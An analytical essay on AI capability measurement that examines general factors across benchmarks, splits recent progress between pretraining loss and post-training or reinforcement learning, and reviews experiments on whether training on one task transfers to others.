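In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In the parts of the table with no missing scores, two factors (two numbers per model) explained more than 90% of the variance. Their program used five of a model's scores to estimate the rest, with a median error of 3.9 points. In a test on 27 models, the program used only data from before each model's release plus five of that model's own scores, and the median error was 4.8 points.

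With an error of four or five points, the program can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but many of the gains between neighbouring releases are smaller than that. GPT-6 Astra's gains on medicine and four other tests were all below that error. The program could therefore have estimated Astra's approximate level in medicine, but not whether it had improved. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a predictable benchmark can still be worth running because it can show where a model fails.

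Answers to individual questions allow a finer analysis than total scores do. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used the answers of more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks to compare six possible factor structures. They preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark.

The general factor rose steadily with the number of parameters. The factor specific to instruction-following hardly changed with size, but it was much higher in models fine-tuned on instructions. Those models also tended to do worse on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, although this relationship was less reliable. Two models can therefore have the same score but different mixes of abilities. When Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by the general factor alone, only one of those in the leaderboard's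 top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top 10%.

*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) also uses individual questions and finds three factors: quantitative reasoning, common sense about everyday procedures, and resistance to popular misconceptions. On each factor, the five highest-scoring models were so close that any of them could have been first. Several factors can therefore describe models better than one, even if they don't show which model is best on any of them.

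### Adding people to the scale

A single index of ability works worst when it covers both people and models, because no single ranking of the tests by difficulty fits both groups. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

A four-axis version of the ECI from the summer of 2026 includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, and scores each model and group on four abilities instead of one. The axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The best models were ahead of every human group in science, behind human experts on the puzzles, and roughly level with skilled non-specialists on agentic tasks. No recent model had taken the tests that define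 the fourth axis, so comparisons on that axis mean little.

The four-axis version predicted scores left out of the calculation much better than a single index did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes unless extra assumptions were added. Its makers assumed that experts are at least as good as average adults on every axis, and that each release in a model family probably improves on the last. The second assumption makes the index poorly suited to testing whether new models improve across the board. The index still shows that a general factor describes how models differ from one another, which can be very different from how they differ from people. For example, a weakness that all models share would not weaken the general factor.

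### Two skills that only seem related

Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Benchmark scores may correlate for a similar reason. Suppose a company releases one model a year, and the models have these scores on two skills:

| Year | Skill A | Skill B | Shared trend | A minus trend | B minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
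| 1 | 22 | 18 | 20 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 38 | 42 | 40 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 62 | 58 | 60 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 78 | 82 | 80 | −2 | 2 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.99, and the first principal component would explain more than 99% of the variance. But subtracting the shared trend of 20 points a year from both changes the correlation to −1. Whenever a model is better than expected for its year at A, it is worse than expected at B, as would happen if the company kept moving the same staff between the two. Subtracting a separately fitted straight line from each skill also gives −1.

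Real scores are less extreme. After Zhu adjusted the 12 benchmarks for release date, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is so small that the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made a similar adjustment for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component fell from 90% of the variance to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated. A model that does well for its release date on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on others.

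The adjustment can also remove too much. If general ability rises over time, subtracting the trend removes part of that ability, so the fall in the factor's share is not evidence against general ability.

Model size, like release date, could raise all scores together. When Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, the average correlation among 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. This probably goes too far, since size explained slightly less than half of the variation in the largest factor, and a larger model may have more general ability. The remaining correlation could still have a mundane cause, such as some developers having better data or more money than others.

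### What rose and fell in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*

The "G" in the title is the first component. Its share of the variance among models from the same period rose and fell, but models kept improving on the component. Krakauer calculated the shares from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
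|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers in GPT-4's era mostly scaled up the same recipe, which improved everything together. Reasoning models then did especially well on problems that need a long search for the answer, and less well on tests of broad recall. This fits the view that RL brings narrower gains than pretraining, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish it.

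Saturation could produce the same fall. By late 2024 the best models all scored high on the knowledge and arithmetic tests, so small chance differences would have affected the correlations more. When Krakauer added each new model to all the earlier ones, instead of analysing each period separately, the share fell only from a peak of 95.5% to 93.3%.

Krakauer also removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and correlated the residuals. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one. But the arithmetic of removing the component is enough to explain the average. The component gave the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so each model's residuals sum to roughly zero, and a model with positive residuals on some benchmarks must have negative ones on others. When residuals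 sum to zero and have equal variance on all K benchmarks, their average correlation is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks.

Scores on competition maths correlated with those on graduate-level science (0.59), and scores on school arithmetic with those on programming (0.53), which suggests a difference between hard reasoning and routine execution. This interpretation is tentative because the data cover only 19 models.

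### Why both worlds produce a general factor

In the deep world, a single ability raises every score, so we would expect a general factor. The contingent world can also produce one. Suppose three companies train models on 12 unrelated skills, spending one, two and three million dollars per skill respectively, and every million adds 20 points to the benchmark for that skill. Their models score 20, 40 and 60 on all 12 benchmarks. Every correlation between benchmarks is 1 and the first principal component explains all the variance, even though training on one skill never improved another.

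Psychologists have had the same argument about people for over a century. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern in test results, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the pattern. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without such a capacity if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. The general factor in people usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in their test results, according to Ilić and Gignac. The larger shares in AI don't show that models are more general than people, because a sample that mixes old and new models is more like a class with pupils of every age, where the older pupils tend to do better on every test.

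A strong general factor justifies using one index to compare models on work similar to the benchmarks. It also makes odd results easier to spot, such as a maths score far above what a model's other scores predict. It can't show that training on maths improves a model's work on contracts, or that a model with a higher index will be better at a job that no benchmark resembles. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

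Additional factors are somewhat better evidence for distinguishing the two worlds. If "Claudiness" or the skill-specific factors in open models are real, they rule out the purely deep world, because developers can raise some abilities without raising the rest to match. But the fact that these factors are weak doesn't rule out the contingent world, since companies that compete for the same customers may work on the same skills. Distinguishing transfer from parallel investment requires experiments on training.

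## How much of the gain came from pretraining and how much from post-training

Comparing benchmark scores with pretraining loss can help show which stage of training made models better. Outsiders could do this only with open models until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models. Anthropic published a curve of its own on 4 December.

### Two published curves

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the company has since reached losses below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The table converts these losses into perplexity and into the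 typical probability the model gives the right token (the geometric mean over the text).

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model with the mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The rise from 40% to 47% understates the improvement on hard tokens, because many tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. If both models predicted three quarters of the tokens correctly and with certainty, the remaining quarter would account for all of the loss. The average loss on those hard tokens would then fall from 3.64 to 3.04, making the correct token 1.8 times as probable on average. No model can reach a loss of zero, because programmers make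 some arbitrary choices that nobody could predict. The lowest possible loss on this text is unknown, so it is also unclear what share of the possible improvement OpenAI has already made.

On OpenAI's curve, the loss fell by only about 0.01 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. Some of that flatness may come from the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, since thezvi notes that the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a larger improvement than the chart shows. The problem doesn't affect comparisons among GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which share a tokenizer.

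Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable in shape but not in level. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, as OpenAI's did, but the change is less clear. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks the change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

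### The same loss with very different scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply to Pachocki, who wants AI companies to adopt shared limits based partly on loss. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, and uses both companies' models as examples. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index with internal benchmarks added. The last column gives Epoch AI's own scores for the same models.

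| Model | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell 14 times as much, but the AECI rose by only ten points. For these models, changes made after pretraining mattered much more than improvements to the base model. The two indexes never differ by more than two points here, so Anthropic's internal benchmarks don't explain the pattern.

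This is close to a natural experiment, since o1 and o3 probably use GPT-4o's base model or a closely related one. But reasoning models also write much longer answers, so the 22-point gain reflects both RL and more computation per answer. Some gains at constant loss also came from something other than reasoning. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored three or four points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Anthropic did not introduce its reasoning mode until Claude 3.7.

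Open models provide cleaner comparisons because their developers say which base model they used. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 and released it less than a month after V3. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, which scored 144.8 and 139.0. Reasoning training therefore added 6.6 points for DeepSeek and 5.8 for Alibaba, much less than the 14 points between GPT-4o and o1. The gain evidently depends on how much reasoning training a company does and how good its ordinary model's post-training already was.

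GPT-4.5 complicates the comparison because it never had reasoning training. The combinations of base model and training look like this on the AECI:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's base, loss 0.904 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| GPT-4.5's base, loss 0.876 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | Never released |

If the two gains add up, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have scored 159. It might have scored higher if RL works better on a stronger base model, which could solve more of the practice problems at least occasionally, or lower if a better base and long reasoning help with many of the same questions. The split between pretraining and post-training depends on how the gains combine, because any extra gain from using both comes from both stages.

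According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not fill the gap at the time because post-training on that scale takes a lot of testing and experiments, which are slower and more expensive with a large new model, and because the company would have needed more high-quality training data. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, above all Anthropic, whose models had been consistently better at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model that scores three points lower on the ECI.

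GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is the closest model to the missing one. thezvi reads its loss as similar to GPT-4.5's, and its ECI score is 158.7, almost exactly what adding the two gains would predict. But GPT-5.5 also benefited from another year of post-training research after o3, so the better base probably contributed less than ten points once the model could reason.

### A regression on open models

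Comparisons between pairs of models depend on which pairs one picks. Ivanov instead used all the open-weight reasoning models for which both an ECI score and the base model were available, apart from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for the machine. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted the equation

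ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient b measures how the index changes with loss at a fixed date. The coefficient c is the change per year at a fixed loss, which Ivanov estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two companies post-train equally good base models a year apart, the later product should therefore score about seven points higher. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores.

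Ivanov calculated that the best open-weight reasoning models were improving by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%, which suggests that about half of the open frontier's progress since the start of 2025 came from something other than lower loss. Ivanov concludes that if the same held for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

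The calculation assumes that the effects of loss and time are additive and linear, so a year of other improvements raises a small base model's score as much as a very large one's. It also assigns every gain not explained by loss to c. Post-training is probably the largest part of c, but c also includes the effects of longer answers and of imitating stronger closed models. It even includes some pretraining work, such as adding exam-style problems to the data, if that work raises benchmark scores by more than the improvement in loss explains. And if open-weight developers increasingly train for particular benchmarks, as Epoch suspects some do, part of the 6.9 points isn't progress in capability.

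All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-off gain from introducing reasoning. Including that gain would reduce pretraining's share of progress since 2023. Ivanov tried several variations, such as using only one company's models, and the estimate changed but stayed within the error bars.

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. OpenAI's releases allow a rough check, because the loss of its models hardly changed between o3 and GPT-5.2. Over those eight months, their score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147.1 to 153.3, or 9.5 points a year. This is slightly above Ivanov's interval and about two thirds of the 14 points a year that Epoch found for the best reasoning models. Two models can't establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to think that post-training mattered less at OpenAI than among open developers.

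### The index sped up in 2024

The index rose faster once companies began to invest heavily in post-training, as it should have if post-training drove so much progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. A separate Epoch analysis found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning.

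These dates are approximate. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so either the estimate is somewhat early or other improvements had already begun to help. Epoch AI also tested for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models made the best predictions. Reasoning brought an immediate jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

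The agreement between the three measures is weaker evidence of a broad speedup than it seems, because all three rely on checkable tasks. If RL helps most with those tasks, progress on all three measures would speed up together even if other abilities improved no faster.

OpenAI was responsible for most of the acceleration in 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company's pace had roughly doubled once. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reasoning training, as OpenAI's had a year earlier. Many people had instead attributed it to coding agents that help with Anthropic's research.

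Epoch AI's scores support the timing but not such a neat doubling:

| Company | Models compared | Period | ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | March 2023 to May 2024 | 126.2 to 128.8 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2024 to April 2026 | 142.7 to 161.7 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February 2024 to September 2025 | 126.5 to 146.9 | 12.9 |
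| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22.4 |

Before its acceleration, Anthropic was already improving almost as fast as OpenAI did after its own. The rates also depend on the choice of models. Claude Fable 5 belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier releases. If the last period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out less than two weeks before Fable 5, Anthropic's rate falls from 22.4 points a year to 16.4. A good part of its speed-up may therefore come from pretraining a bigger base model.

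dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reached a similar conclusion from different data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and dprkay redrew its chart of AECI scores. A jump with the arrival of Mythos, the first model of the larger class, fits the data quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times as steep. A jump without a steeper slope doesn't fit. The public can't settle how much each part contributed, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

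nostalgebraist's explanation is therefore more convincing for OpenAI, whose loss was flat when its scores took off. At Anthropic, reasoning training and larger base models both advanced at about the time of the speed-up.

### OpenAI's loss sped up in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall faster about two years after the index sped up. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two connected straight lines to the published losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll, other reasonable fits give a ratio between four and ten.

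The ratio is so uncertain partly because the early line averages two different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Almost any improvement would look like an enormous acceleration compared with the flat period alone. The absolute pace is easier to interpret. At 0.156 a year, the loss would take about 11 months to fall from GPT-4o's level to 0.76, and another five or six to reach Pachocki's range of 0.70 to 0.68.

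Neither the ECI nor METR's MCI has a matching break in 2026. METR had thought such a break plausible because loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. The ECI is precise enough to rule out a large break. At 14 points a year, OpenAI's best score would have risen about eight points between February and the release of GPT-6 Astra in the autumn. It actually rose about ten. Doubling the pace would have raised it about 16 points, but a 25% speed-up would have added only two points, which is within the error of a single score.

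Dividing the rise in the index by the fall in loss makes the mismatch clearer. The ECI scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are from an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, and the last row is an estimate from METR's trend line.

| Step | Fall in loss | Rise in ECI | Points per 0.01 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.08 | 7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 0.002 | 18 | 91 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.028 | 9 | 3.2 |
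| OpenAI's best model, February to autumn 2026 | About 0.1 | About 10 | About 1 |

Post-training presumably added something in 2026 as well, so a fall of 0.01 in loss added at most about one point. If the same rate applied in 2025, lower loss accounts for about three of GPT-4.5's nine points. The other six could have come from nine months of better post-training. They could also reflect world knowledge, since a bigger model remembers more facts, which a test on program code would barely measure. Or each 0.01 may add fewer points now that the loss is lower.

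### Why the two curves bend in different years

In a research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that two differences between models affect benchmark scores. One is how well the base model predicts each token, which loss measures. The other is how effectively the model uses additional output tokens, for example by working through a problem for longer. Techkoll reports that METR thinks the balance between the two has varied over time at OpenAI. Both indexes let models write long answers, so progress in either ability can raise a score.

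On this account, OpenAI's models became much better at using long answers in 2024 and 2025 while their predictions hardly improved, and then in 2026 their predictions improved quickly. For the index to keep rising at the same pace, progress in using long answers must have slowed at about the same time. That would be a coincidence, unless OpenAI moved people and computing power from RL to pretraining. METR presents this account as a hypothesis, in a type of note it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

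Giving old and new models the same benchmarks with no room for reasoning would test the hypothesis. If it is right, scores should be nearly flat for models released before early 2026 and rise sharply for later ones. Pachocki's remark about smarter models without written reasoning fits this prediction, but he gave no figures. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI built for quick answers, scored 143.6 in May 2026, only six points more than GPT-4.5 had scored 14 months earlier. That is close to the old pace for models without reasoning, but it is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because the model came out soon after the break and may not use OpenAI's best base.

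A simpler possibility is that products lag behind their base models. A company has to adapt its post-training to each new base model, and early versions may not use all of that model's capabilities. If so, the index should rise faster in 2027 even if loss stops falling.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the loss fell so fast mostly for ordinary reasons. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, described a new model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and then used the computing power it had built up for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart, which is enough time for such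 runs, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest ones take three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the long flat stretch well, and it also fits Anthropic's smoother curve, since a company that never stopped improving its base models has no backlog to release. It implies that the steep slope is mostly catching up and won't last. Pachocki expects something different, and thinks that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027.

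### Is code a fair test?

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the break is real. He worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measures loss. Thezvi considers this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. Ord also points out that the test consists of code. Developers have been training recent models more heavily on code, so these models may have improved more at predicting code than at predicting anything else.

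Ivanov's data partly answer the second objection. Ivanov measured loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each combining three datasets. Base models that did well on one mixture tended to do well on the others, and estimated progress at constant loss was about the same on all three. But correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's test resembles a single dataset more than a mixture. Ivanov also studied open models, so the result doesn't rule out that OpenAI changed its training data in early 2026 in a way that particularly suited its own codebase.

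If Ord is right, the general improvement in OpenAI's base models was smaller than the chart suggests, which is enough to explain why the index has no break. Anthropic's faster decline in 2026, on different data, is slight evidence against this. OpenAI could test Ord's claim directly by publishing the same 13 models' losses on recent novels, news and scientific papers.

According to oaoage, Kaplan also writes that a developer can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit on loss would also encourage companies to rely more on RL, which could be more dangerous. Even an honest developer might lower its loss by adding training data that happens to resemble the test. Loss is therefore most reliable for comparing models from one company that use the same tokenizer and similar data. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 fit that description much better than the 13 models from GPT-3.5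 onwards do.

### More computing power or better methods

A developer can lower pretraining loss by training a larger model on more data or by finding a method that gets more from the same compute. RL can also improve through greater scale or better methods. Dividing the gains between pretraining and post-training therefore doesn't show how developers achieved them.

GPT-4.5 was mainly an increase in scale. Lockwood reports that, according to OpenAI's team, each whole GPT number stood for about a hundredfold increase, so half a number would be about tenfold. That increase lowered the loss by only about 0.03 compared with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5's disappointing reception added to talk that scaling was dead. Raschka takes the lower losses of 2026 as confirmation that pretraining had not plateaued and had only attracted less attention than RL. But Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against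 training compute instead of date. If the loss fell sharply between two models trained with equal compute, the drop would have to come from better methods.

For Anthropic, Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, has contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. He says Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of this number have typically been too high. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers need a lot of computing power to run the experiments that lead to better methods, even if the final training run is fairly small.

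Better methods can also produce broad or narrow gains. A more efficient pretraining method could improve prediction on every type of text, while a better way to generate mathematics practice problems might improve mathematical ability and little else. Kaplan's statement that methods mattered more than scale therefore fits both the view that one general ability is improving and the view that developers improve models task by task.

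### The index leans toward what RL trains

All these estimates are based on the ECI or a similar measure of capability. Most of the ECI's benchmarks are verifiable tasks, so RL will account for more of the measured progress than it would on an index that tested speeches, negotiations and long-term plans.

Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks, eight with checkable answers and two without. A better base model raises every score by 6 points, while RL raises each score on the eight checkable benchmarks by 15 points and each of the other two by 1.

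| | Better base model | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Eight checkable benchmarks | 6 | 15 |
| Two other benchmarks | 6 | 1 |
| Average of all ten | 6 | 12.2 |

On average, RL contributed twice as much as pretraining in this example, but for a user whose work resembles the other two benchmarks, pretraining contributed six times as much as RL. These numbers are invented, and RL may help a great deal with work that a program can't grade. But the published figures would look the same if it didn't. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is good evidence that post-training can raise the index a lot without a better base model, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement extends to tasks that OpenAI never trained the model to do.

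## Does training on some tasks improve performance on others?

The transfer experiments published since early 2025 mostly use small open models, because outsiders can train them. In these experiments, training on one kind of task does improve performance on others, but unevenly, and it sometimes damages skills the model already had.

### The same game with a different rule

The smallest step away from the training task is a change in one of its rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, on a card game in which it had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a second task, the model followed directions through a city, giving its moves as compass points in training and as "left" or "right"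 in the test. After initial fine-tuning on examples, the model received either more fine-tuning or RL.

| Test with the new rule | Before | After more fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

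RL improved performance under the new rule in every test, though by less than four points in the card game, while more fine-tuning always reduced it. The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is so large that the fine-tuned model probably kept answering in compass points regardless of its instructions. The paper's title became a slogan in the field (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). But RL still needed some fine-tuning first, because without the initial examples the model's output was too erratic for RL to improve.

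### From mathematics to other subjects

Transfer between subjects is a harder test. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one copy on worked solutions from a larger model and trained another by RL with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives the average over four tests of each type.

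| Tests | Base model | Fine-tuning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, programming and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning and RL both improved mathematics scores by more than 20 points. Fine-tuning more than halved scores on tasks that need little reasoning, whereas RL raised them. The paper lists RL's average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0, but the four scores it reports average 51.0.

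A likely reason is that RL reinforces text the model could already write, while fine-tuning makes it imitate every token of another model's solution, including its style. Huan and colleagues found that RL changed the model's predictions much less than fine-tuning did. On mathematics, the tokens that RL shifted were mostly logical words such as "But" and "So".

Part of this apparent transfer may only be better formatting. A base model can give the right answer and still score zero because the grading program can't find it in the output. On the planning test, the base model scored 10.7 and both trained models scored above 65. Without that test, RL's average gain on other reasoning tests falls from 21 points to about 10, and fine-tuning's falls from 15 points to about 1.

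The same problem is easier to see in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). RL on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. One test was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, so guessing scores about 10%. The base model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%. A model fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Because that is far worse than guessing, the model was almost certainly giving answers in a form the grader didn't accept, so the score isn't evidence that it had lost its knowledge.

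Other experiments have found transfer that formatting doesn't explain. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to construct mathematical counterexamples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model already formatted its answers correctly and scored 83%. RL raised the score to 88%, while fine-tuning alone gave 82%. The gain is modest and the subject closely related, but the result is more trustworthy than a 36-point jump on MMLU-Pro.

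### From checkable problems to conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions between mathematics and open-ended conversation. They used RL to train copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. A program checked the final answer for mathematics, while a reward model (a model trained on human preferences) scored the whole response for conversation.

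| Training | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) | AlpacaEval (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training a model on conversation improved its mathematics almost as much as training it on mathematics did. The share of MATH500 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the gain did not come from formatting. The conversation prompts covered many subjects and may have included some mathematics, but the model never received a reference answer.

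Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. Mathematics training improved conversation a good deal, but its gain on AlpacaEval was less than half that of conversation training. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields reached only 30.3 on that test, so more checkable data didn't close the gap. Mathematics training also had uneven effects on other tasks with right answers, raising the programming score by 24 points but leaving the graduate-level science score unchanged.

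Another model judged the conversations, and its scores may reflect the same preferences as the reward model's. On Arena-Hard, the gap was still 77.0 to 62.8 after an adjustment for length and formatting, but other aspects of style could have affected the scores.

### Which subjects help which others?

RL doesn't seem to teach one general skill, since its benefits depend partly on which subject a model practises on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples from one of six fields at a time. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training on almost any field. They improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (working out what a program will do without running it) unless they had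 trained on that kind of task.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned plenty of mathematics, programming and science in pretraining, which any RL could bring out, while the other fields required new learning. Training on other fields also raised scores on easy tests, but did little or nothing for scores on the hardest ones. Training the 7B model on harder mathematics problems instead of a general mix raised its score on the AIME competition from 15.8 to 21.7, but lowered its score on a simple programming test from 82.3 to 73.1.

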